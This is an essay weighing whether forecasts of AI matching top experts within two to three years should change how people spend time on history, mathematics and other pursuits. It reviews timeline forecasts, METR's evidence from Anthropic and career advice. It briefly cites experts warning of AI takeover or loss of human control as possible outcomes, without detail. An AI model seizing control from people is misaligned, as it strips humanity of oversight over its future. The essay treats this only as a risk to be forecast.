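# Whether AI timelines of two to three years should change how much time people spend on other intellectual pursuits

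## What the question asks

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to match or pass the best human experts within two or three years. Anyone who takes that seriously and spends time on a field other than AI, such as mathematics, history or philosophy, has to decide whether to go on as before. *Letter to a PhD student*, by the mathematician David Bessis, replies to someone in that position. The student was finishing a doctorate in a subject other than pure mathematics and had come across claims that artificial general intelligence was one to three years away and would do all intellectual labour. The student asked whether the great research that many people seemed to be doing was "all for naught".

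The worry is older than the current forecasts. After AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat a world champion in 2016, a doctoral student writing in the MIT Alumni Association's *Grad Life* wondered how long it would be before an "AlphaGradStudent" did the work better, and whether research that did not help build such machines would then be useless. Both students move directly from a forecast about machines to a judgment about their own work. Getting from one to the other takes several more steps, starting with defining the terms.

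### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Forecasters make this definition more precise in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists stricter targets, such as AI that equals or beats the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can meet one definition of AGI but not another, so further evidence about what the system can do will not settle whether AGI has arrived.

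Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by AI's effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by ability. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016 and later found that most people who encountered it imagined something far too small. It charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, which changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. From here on, "the change" means the arrival of transformative AI, whether it turns out well or badly.

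AGI could exist for some time before it changes society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when society measurably shifts. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. AI may well spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Which date matters depends on the person. The first matters most to someone racing to prove a theorem, because a system that can prove it might do so before it is released. Someone who reads history after work has more reason to care when jobs and daily life will change.

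A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It is properly a spread of probabilities over dates, such as a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by the end of 2029 and 80 per cent by 2045. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, here the end of 2029. A forecaster with a median of three years gives even odds that it will take longer, and in this example a one in five chance that it will take more than eighteen years, though people tend to hear such a median as "in three years". Medians also vary widely with the wording of the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

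The phrase "for naught" also needs explaining. Something has instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference with a series of "why" questions. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and eventually the answers have to stop at something that is good in itself. Philosophers disagree about which things are good in this way. One of the longest lists, William Frankena's, includes knowledge, understanding, aesthetic experience, achievement, and adventure and novelty, so many intellectual pursuits may have final value.

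Many writers use "intrinsic value" for the same idea. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish the two. A thing has intrinsic value if its value depends only on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. The difference matters for discovery, because being the first to prove a theorem depends on nobody else having proved it, which is not an internal property of the proof. If being first is good for its own sake, it has final but not intrinsic value in this sense, and other people or machines can take that value away by proving the theorem first.

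In economics, the opportunity cost of an hour is the best alternative a person gives up by spending it as they do. The economist David Henderson gives the case of a student who pays $4,000 a year in tuition and could have earned $20,000 by working instead, so lost earnings make up five-sixths of the year's cost. A marginal hour is one more hour added to, or taken from, what a person already spends on an activity. A Macmillan economics textbook illustrates it with a student deciding whether to study chemistry for another hour or use that hour for economics or sleep. Each additional hour usually brings less benefit than the one before, as a second glass of lemonade does on a hot day in Econlib's example. Thinking at the margin also means ignoring hours already spent. A doctoral student near the end would consider only how to use the remaining months, because no choice can recover the earlier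 years.

### Worth, timing and amount

People who say that short timelines should change how they spend their time may mean that a pursuit is worth more or less than it was, that they should do it earlier or later, or that they should spend more or fewer hours on it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a retired teacher spends six hours a week on the history of her village, as practice for a larger book on the county that she plans to write in ten years. She then becomes convinced that transformative AI is three years away. If AI will have written the county's history by the time she gets to it, her hours lose their value as practice. They are worth less than she thought but no more urgent, because the loss is the same whenever she spends them. If she still prefers them to anything else she could do with the time, six hours a week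 is still the right amount.

Now suppose she had never thought about the county, but would love to be the first to work out who built the mill, from papers that nobody has read. Finding out would mean as much to her, and take as long, as before. But she had planned to finish the church first, and once AI has read the papers there will be nothing left for her to discover. She should do the mill now and the church afterwards, still at six hours a week.

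Or suppose she has no such ambitions and reads the parish registers for pleasure. Her daughter is a translator whose job looks unlikely to last, and two hours a week of her mother's help would make it easier to train for something else. The mother enjoys the registers as much as ever and has no deadline for reading them, but she now spends four hours a week on them instead of six because the other two would do more good spent helping her daughter.

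A careful enough calculation would consider worth, timing and alternatives together, but in practice people give a reason that supports one of the three claims and draw a conclusion about another. *Humanity's Last Prowess*, an online essay, argues that AGI will be able to speed up every other technology, and that work unrelated to AGI is therefore "a waste of time at this point". The premise is about timing, and it supports putting off tasks that will be quick later. But "a waste" is a judgement of worth, and the essay then moves to amount when it concludes that every smart person should turn to the AGI transition. Even if the premise is right, it applies only to work that people do for results that can wait. The essay itself makes an exception for longevity research, on the grounds that some people will otherwise die before AGI comes, and it gives no reason against activities that people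 pursue for their own sake, such as reading Thucydides.

### What an hour of study can bring

"Other intellectual pursuits" here means study, research and reading in fields other than AI. Their benefits come at different times, so an AI timeline can matter much more for some than for others.

Time spent on an intellectual pursuit can bring enjoyment and understanding immediately or soon after. A reader who follows a proof sees why it works, and nothing that happens in 2029 can undo that. The time can also be useful later, which is what people usually mean by investing in themselves. For example, someone might take a statistics course to use throughout a career, or learn a language's grammar to read its literature. This later benefit is instrumental even when it leads only to more enjoyment.

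Being first to discover something is scarcer. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman compares mathematicians with the polar explorers Amundsen and Scott, and writes that a territory, "once seen, can't be seen first again". Lederman fears that machines will discover everything and leave no room for lives of discovery. Lederman adds that this fear doesn't depend on whether it happens in two years, twenty or two hundred, so it concerns the worth of discovery, and short timelines only bring the loss closer.

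The remaining return is skill in directing AI, which means knowing a field well enough to set a good problem and judge the answer. Bessis gave this as one reason for the student to continue, because training now would help the student work with whatever technology comes later. A graduate student in number theory might hope for all of these returns from an afternoon's work, while someone reading a novel may get only enjoyment and be content with that.

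### Four ways the change could turn out

The worst outcome is human extinction, or a loss of control over AI that leaves people alive but no longer in charge of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts of a related risk, that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100. With slow progress, the figure for 2100 was 2 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to the worst outcome, because extinction is much worse than the catastrophe described and a loss of control need not kill anyone.

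In a much happier outcome, people live well while AI does the intellectual work. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, expects such a life to bring "a surfeit of meaning" that will exhaust people for quite a long time, whereas many other descriptions show people idle.

People could also lose their livelihoods without getting the good life. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital, such as data centres and software, an increasingly general substitute for labour, so the owners of capital have less need to pay people for their time. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes such a future, in which AI pushes people out of most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad.

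Finally, the change may be much smaller than forecasters expect. In the mildest scenario from Britain's Government Office for Science, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, and job losses stay within certain sectors. Strictly speaking, transformative AI would then be late or would never have arrived. The Office attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios and warns that the future may mix them or move from one to another, so a person might lose a job in 2028 and be living very well in 2035.

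The table takes an hour of study spent today, before the change, and gives what becomes of each return on it.

| Return | Extinction or loss of control | People live well, AI does the intellectual work | People lose their livelihoods | Change much smaller than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and understanding now | Already had | Already had | Already had | Already had |
| Usefulness later | Lost in extinction; uncertain if people live on | Kept for private uses, mostly lost for paid ones | Private uses kept if time allows; pay lost | Kept |
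| Being first | Kept if won in time, perhaps with nobody left to know | Kept if won in time; little left to win afterwards | Kept if won in time; little left to win afterwards | Kept, and still open |
| Skill in directing AI | Probably lost | Depends on whether AI still needs direction | Depends on whether AI still needs direction | Kept |

The row for usefulness later matters a great deal to an amateur, perhaps a nurse, who studies ancient Greek four hours a week because she wants to read Homer in the original. As a beginner, she spends most of those hours on verb endings, and she may be three years away from reading Homer.

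If the change comes in three years and kills everyone, she will have gained almost nothing from learning the verb endings. If people lose control of AI but live on, she may still get to read Homer, though it would be rash to count on it. If people live well while AI does the intellectual work, she keeps the full benefit, because she wanted to read the poem herself, even if AI can by then translate it better than any scholar. She may also have far more than four hours a week for it. A student who had learned Greek to earn money as a translator would lose nearly all the benefit in the same outcome, which is why the table separates private uses from paid ones. If she loses her livelihood, she still knows the language and the book is cheap, but she may not have quiet evenings to read it, and she probably can't make money as a tutor. If the change turns out small, she keeps the full benefit, and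 giving up Greek in 2026 would have meant missing Homer for no reason.

The other rows matter less in her case. She gets some enjoyment now and will get more once she starts reading. She was never likely to be first to discover anything about Homer, so she has little to lose if AI gets there first, and Greek probably does little for her skill with AI. Her main risk is that the change comes early and goes badly, before the hours she spends preparing to read have paid off. She could reduce that risk without giving up any Greek by reading easy passages beside a translation from the first month and postponing some of the verb tables.

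Other people's rows will differ, even with the same timeline. Writing about governments and investors, Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still reach different conclusions because their values and options differ. The same is true of a nurse and a number theorist. A person who now expects the change within three years might give other pursuits fewer hours because something else has become more pressing, or more hours because the chance to pursue them is running out. They might also keep the same hours as before, or, like the nurse with her Homer, spend the same number of hours differently.

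## How reliable forecasts of two to three years are

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters brought their timelines forward, some by years. Their dates are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has named the main ones. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which matches the stricter definitions of AGI. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

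### Who expects what

The AI Futures Project has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, sounded less sure two weeks later. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2027 slightly more likely than not and said it might be 2028 or 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

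Patel's view changed a good deal within a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was puzzled that people with short timelines also had high hopes for training AI on tasks with checkable answers, since a machine that learned as people do would make such training pointless. By the following November, AI's results in mathematics had persuaded Patel that training on checkable answers was enough to take AI very far. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because a company can test whether a new training method works and doesn't much care whether anyone understands why.

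Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

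Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects timelines longer than two to three years. The short forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so efficiently that a fixed stock of computing power yields perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a loop to trust it much.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 |
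|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
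| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50 per cent in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through the feedback loop | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The forecasts by Christiano and by Lifland and colleagues are for a world in which nobody slows AI down. Someone planning their next few years also has to account for a possible slowdown. The more likely they think it is that governments or companies will hold AI back, the later they should expect these milestones.

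### From coding ability to a date

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast dates partly on a mathematical model. The current version, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), estimates when AI will automate coding and then simulates how much AI research speeds up as AI does more of it.

For the coding step, the group at first relied on "time horizons" measured by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for coding tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The forecaster decides how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, counts the doublings required to reach it, and multiplies that number by the time each doubling takes.

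Suppose the horizon today is one hour at an 80 per cent success rate, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. Reaching it would take between twelve and thirteen doublings, or 69 months at five and a half months each. If one working year is enough and each doubling takes four months, the wait falls to 44 months. Kokotajlo made these two changes in early 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he shortened the doubling time because newly tested models had continued a fast trend, and he lowered the requirement because one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The second change was a judgement about what coding requires that no measurement could have settled.

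By August 2026 the group preferred to start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The part of the uplift above 1 is assumed to grow exponentially. If uplift is now U, the Automated Coder arrives at uplift A, and the excess doubles every D months, the wait in months is

D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 now and would be 20 for an Automated Coder, and that its excess over 1 doubles every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in a survey, while a METR study of programmers found between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to the spring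 of 2030. Keeping Kokotajlo's 2 but shortening the doubling time to three and a half months, as the staff surveys suggest, moves it to late 2027.

The full model also accounts for growth in computing power and for automation speeding up its own progress. The group ran it on a third measure as well, AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously leaned towards inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

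### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The November forecasts draw most heavily on one investigation, in which METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including other companies' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

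Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They therefore tried several other ways of estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. They could not confidently explain why the model had been so far off, which is a reason to treat its new dates with care, even though progress had been faster than expected.

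The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later reconsidered. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. As researchers become more productive, a company would naturally give them more experiments to run, so some of the speed-up probably comes from the extra computing power for experiments.

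Tadepalli also doubts people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. If AI really made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of them to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because the older model was also useful and the two companies differ, but it suggests that estimates from staff surveys are too high.

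### Medians that moved later and then earlier

A few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs was 2027, the year used in the title of the AI 2027 scenario. By early 2026 his median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. Lifland's median for that second milestone was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 by November. Part of the shift to later dates came from a new forecasting model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help before that point was lower.

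The forecast dates moved earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, while their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The forecasts changed only slightly more in August. In November Lifland joined the others in giving at least a 35 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, a year after naming 2035 as the median.

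Forecasters should change their minds when evidence comes in, and these forecasters publish their changes, unlike most people with opinions about AI. But some of these changes have little to do with events. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster said their views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected this after rechecking the numbers and admitted that their own views "aren't that stable on reflection".

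Swings of this size matter most when a plan includes a step that cannot be undone. A doctoral student in history might resign her place after hearing a forecaster give a median of 2027. A year or so later, the same forecaster says 2030. She could have finished her doctorate by then, but the university has given her place and funding to someone else. If she had taken a leave of absence or cut her research to three days a week, she could have changed course with every update. Since the forecast may well swing again, she should check before resigning that it would still be the right choice under every date the forecaster has named in the last two years.

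Waiting for the forecasts to stabilize can also cause irreversible losses. If a linguist puts off recording the last speakers of a dialect until then, the speakers may die first.

### Ord's case for a broad spread

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that most people should hold neither short nor long timelines but spread their probability over a wide range of dates. The argument runs roughly like this:

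1. Well-informed people disagree widely about the date, even though they all revise their views as evidence comes in.
2. They come from different fields and bring different evidence and rules of thumb, and no single person is in a good position to judge all of it.
3. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must therefore think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed person sees the matter more clearly, when between two such people this happens half the time.
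4. Many of the experts have broad spreads of their own.

In the forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord examined, the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would have come by then. He gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come within a year and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would say that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, and that this would be a better summary of the forecast than "four years". Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from three years to a hundred.

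Long projects can still be worthwhile because the range of plausible timelines is broad. A book takes about five years from planning to having an influence, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

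Someone whose forecast covers a narrow range of dates can reply that the experts are no longer equally credible, because events have favoured one side. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting geopolitics, had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

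Erdil's forecast dates have also moved steadily earlier. In a conversation that Epoch AI published in early 2025, Erdil expected it to take about thirty years for AI to be able to do every remote job, down from forty in late 2023. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, so the expected date has moved more than twenty years earlier in three years, although the wording of the milestone has varied. Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, asked why someone who keeps revising in one direction doesn't make the whole revision at once. Erdil answered that there had been too few revisions to show a bias, but that answer is less convincing after two more in the same direction.

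This is a good reason to move the middle of the spread earlier than Ord's 2038, but a much weaker reason to narrow the spread. Todd's comparison covers eighteen months of progress, and a forecaster who is right about that can still be wrong about how hard the last steps are. People with short timelines have also sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. A spread that gave a probability of less than 4 per cent to what METR found three months later was also too narrow, regardless of the direction of the error.

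Deferring to others does not always lead to a later forecast. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* reported that deferring made their spread a little wider and their median later, but also raised their probability of a very early arrival, so it made little difference overall.

### From automated research to the end of human contribution

Knowing exactly when AI research will be automated would not tell us when people's own intellectual work will stop being useful. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes three claims that many people in AI safety hold together: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Someone could accept one of these claims and doubt the next.

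Automating coding is the earliest step and the best measured. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Automating research takes more than automating coding, because an AI that writes all of a company's code may still choose poor experiments.

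People with longer timelines usually dispute the step from there to superintelligence, and Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence doesn't bear on it. A system that is superhuman at AI research can improve its own training, but to become a better diplomat or surgeon it may need data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. In the Epoch AI conversation, Erdil argued that everyday abilities, such as carrying out a plan as circumstances change, might be harder for machines than mathematics because they have been evolving in humans for far longer. Kokotajlo replied that such weaknesses will disappear relatively quickly once AI research is automated. Nobody has yet automated AI research, so neither of them can point to a precedent.

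The last step matters most to somebody deciding what to study, but forecasters discuss it least. In a 2026 exchange about it on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that AI was nearing or passing expert ability in so many areas that most people should plan on only one to three more years of productive contribution. Another found this plausible but expected most of today's workforce to remain able to contribute until some time in the 2030s, partly because building billions of robots takes time.

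The participants found that only part of their disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. The one with the longer estimate also thought society was more likely to slow AI down. They also noticed that an estimate of when people will stop contributing depends partly on the chance that AI kills everyone.

The participant who had claimed one to three years then bet a third participant on whether fewer than half of Americans of core working age would have jobs in August 2029. The stakes were 50 dollars against 75, which would be fair odds if the chance were 40 per cent. They had adjusted the stakes because a catastrophe might prevent anyone from collecting, so 40 per cent isn't a straightforward forecast. Even so, someone who tells most people to plan on one to three years did not offer odds that treated mass joblessness by 2029 as near certain.

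Employment is a poor measure of intellectual contribution. In 2027, AI might beat a mathematician to every proof they attempt, yet the mathematician might go on teaching for another decade. A retired teacher researching who built the village mill could still be the first to find out, even in a world with superintelligence, as long as nobody has scanned the relevant papers.

### What to assume

A reasonable working estimate is about a one-in-three chance that AI will match the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by the end of 2029. That is between Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent for the next three years and Kokotajlo's more than 50 per cent. The chance might reach 50 per cent by about 2035, between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040, and the estimate should leave at least a 10 per cent chance that it still hasn't happened by 2050. These are rough judgements, and readers who trust one forecaster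 more than the others should adjust them.

People should still be able to do useful intellectual work for some time after AI reaches the forecast milestone. Nobody can estimate well how long, and it will differ between fields. The period will probably be shorter for proving stated theorems than for work that depends on unscanned papers or on talking to people.

A reader persuaded by Kokotajlo would raise the probability that AI surpasses the best human experts in most fields by 2030 from one in three to a little over a half. That reader would still need a plan for the nearly even chance that this doesn't happen.

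## The argument for moving time from other fields to AI

Someone who accepts even a one-in-three chance that AI will match the best human experts by the end of 2029 may wonder why they are still spending time on anything else. The case for switching runs roughly like this:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. It could still turn out well or badly.
3. One person's hours can make a good outcome more likely.
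4. Other pursuits can wait until after the change, or AI will then do them better than people can now.
5. So people should move their marginal hours from other pursuits to AI.

*Humanity's Last Prowess* makes the most sweeping version of the argument, calling work unrelated to AGI a waste of time. But it lists many other projects as still worth working on, including preventing a third world war, slowing climate change, producing more energy, building robots, connecting brains to computers and settling Mars as a backup for humanity. It also includes the technology and infrastructure these projects depend on, so a metallurgist's current work would probably qualify, though a historian or pure mathematician would have a much harder time making that case.

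The list also includes aims that can conflict, since it recommends building more computing power and creating AGI as well as making AGI less likely to be destructive. Someone who moves to AI because it might go badly has little reason to help it arrive sooner. The argument only supports time spent making the change go better, so "working on AI" below refers only to that.

### What Todd advises

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave a more careful version of the argument in an interview about his 2026 book of the same name. He described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years and reach AGI between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls for decades.

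Some people think everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and help would be worth most. Todd thinks this makes sense for people with established careers, who can't increase their influence much by waiting. A student who has just started college might not graduate by 2029, and someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate. Todd therefore advises most people to plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, but with more urgency than they would have needed ten years ago.

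Much of the advice is for people without technical training. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed said they were short of people for management, hiring and accounting. They also need people who can write, deal with the press or work in government, and Todd sees openings for lawyers, historians and economists. Some of the problems are mainly social or legal, such as how to stop a few people from using AI to gain extreme power, or what to do if AI systems turn out to be sentient.

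Todd says that people have moved into such work within months. They take a crash course in the main problems, choose a broad type of role, and talk to as many people in the field as they can. He suggests asking each of them what to do next to be in the best position for a particular job in three months. The newcomers then apply for jobs and fellowships and, if they have time, produce a piece of work to show employers. Many of the jobs attract a lot of applicants, and anyone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

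People may also worry that AI would bore them. Todd answers with the story of Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who wanted to keep studying the mind. She tried evidence-based policy instead, moved into AI ethics, and came to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She now finds the subject fascinating. Her story shows that people can become interested in a field after they start working in it, but not how often this happens, because career guides don't usually include people who switched and stayed bored.

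People who keep their current jobs can donate money, help others understand what is happening, or build political support for a pause in AI development. Todd thinks a pause of even a year or two would be very helpful if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and that companies probably won't pause on their own.

### How high the probability has to be

The argument can rest on a fairly low probability of AGI. In reply to *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble*, a commenter on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, wrote that even if most experts doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, a 10 per cent chance is more than enough to justify the movement's work on AI. The commenter added that the movement had only a few hundred people, and that it was reasonable to commit them to such an important problem when nobody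 else was doing effective work on it.

That is a good reason for a few hundred people to work on AI, but a much weaker one for every smart person to do so, because each additional person has less to add.

A 10 per cent chance that AI arrives soon also doesn't show that other pursuits can wait. If the change is probably decades away, an astronomer who puts galaxies aside until afterwards may never go back to them. Even the estimate that AI has even odds of matching the best experts by about 2035 leaves a 50 per cent chance of waiting more than eight years. Someone can reasonably work on AI because of a small chance that it arrives soon, but they need a much higher chance to assume they can return to other pursuits afterwards.

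People who agree on little else think the outcome is still open. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that humanity can share in the benefits if it shows proper foresight and restraint. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post marking a year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, offered free copies because "we need all hands on deck". According to its subtitle, the book explains why superhuman AI would kill everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, evidently think people can still prevent that.

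These people have all chosen to work on AI, and those who thought the outcome couldn't be influenced have probably chosen other work. Still, the evidence doesn't justify confidence that the outcome is already settled. Whether a particular person can affect it is much less certain.

### What one person's hours can do

An astronomer who studies how galaxies form could spend about 5,500 hours on AI over three years, with normal holidays, if he took a job testing AI systems. A bookkeeper who spends her five free hours a week on medieval history could give AI 780 hours instead. If each needs 300 hours to learn enough to be useful, the astronomer finishes learning in about two months and has 5,200 hours left. The bookkeeper needs more than a year of evenings and has 480 left, about one-eleventh as many. The astronomer would also have colleagues who know which problems matter, while the bookkeeper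 would work alone after a day at the office.

The bookkeeper would do better to use a skill she already has. If organisations working on AI are short of accountants, two hours a month on a small AI charity's accounts could easily do more good than a year of evening classes in machine learning.

She could also give money without taking time from medieval history. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd noted that many people who think AI is the most pressing problem still donate to other causes, such as malaria prevention. He thinks it rarely makes sense to work on one cause and donate to another. He gave METR as an example of what money could do. Its staff said they had about thirty excellent projects but only enough people for one or two in the next quarter. Money alone won't produce trained staff by then, but it can help METR compete with AI companies' salaries.

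A defender of the argument might reply that the stakes are so high that even the bookkeeper should spend her 480 hours on AI. If those hours cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion, they would save 0.8 lives on average in a world of eight billion people, not counting anyone born later. But nobody knows whether the reduction would be one in ten billion or one in ten trillion, or whether her work would reduce the danger at all.

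Work meant to make AI safer might even increase the risk. *A simple argument for trying less hard* (Schmied, 2026) lists ways it could do harm. Bad regulation could make matters worse, activists could turn people against AI safety, and safety research could help companies build more capable systems. People worried about AI safety also helped, to varying degrees, to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now competing to build more capable AI. Schmied doubts several of the other worries on the list but thinks nobody can ignore them.

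Schmied also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thinks the odds that such work does good rather than harm are worse than 51 to 49. At exactly 51 to 49, if the good and the harm are equally large, the expected benefit is one-fiftieth of what it would be if the work were certain to do good, so the bookkeeper's 0.8 lives become 0.016. Karnofsky still calls AI safety a great cause and works on it. All the figures in the bookkeeper's sum are invented, and someone could change them by a factor of a thousand in either direction without being obviously wrong, so she can't use the size of the stakes to decide how to spend her evenings.

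A job offer from an organisation that knows the field would be better evidence for the astronomer, because it would mean that people who have seen many applicants think his work would be useful. They may be wrong about whether their approach helps, but they are less likely than he is to misjudge whether he would be good at it.

### Which pursuits can wait

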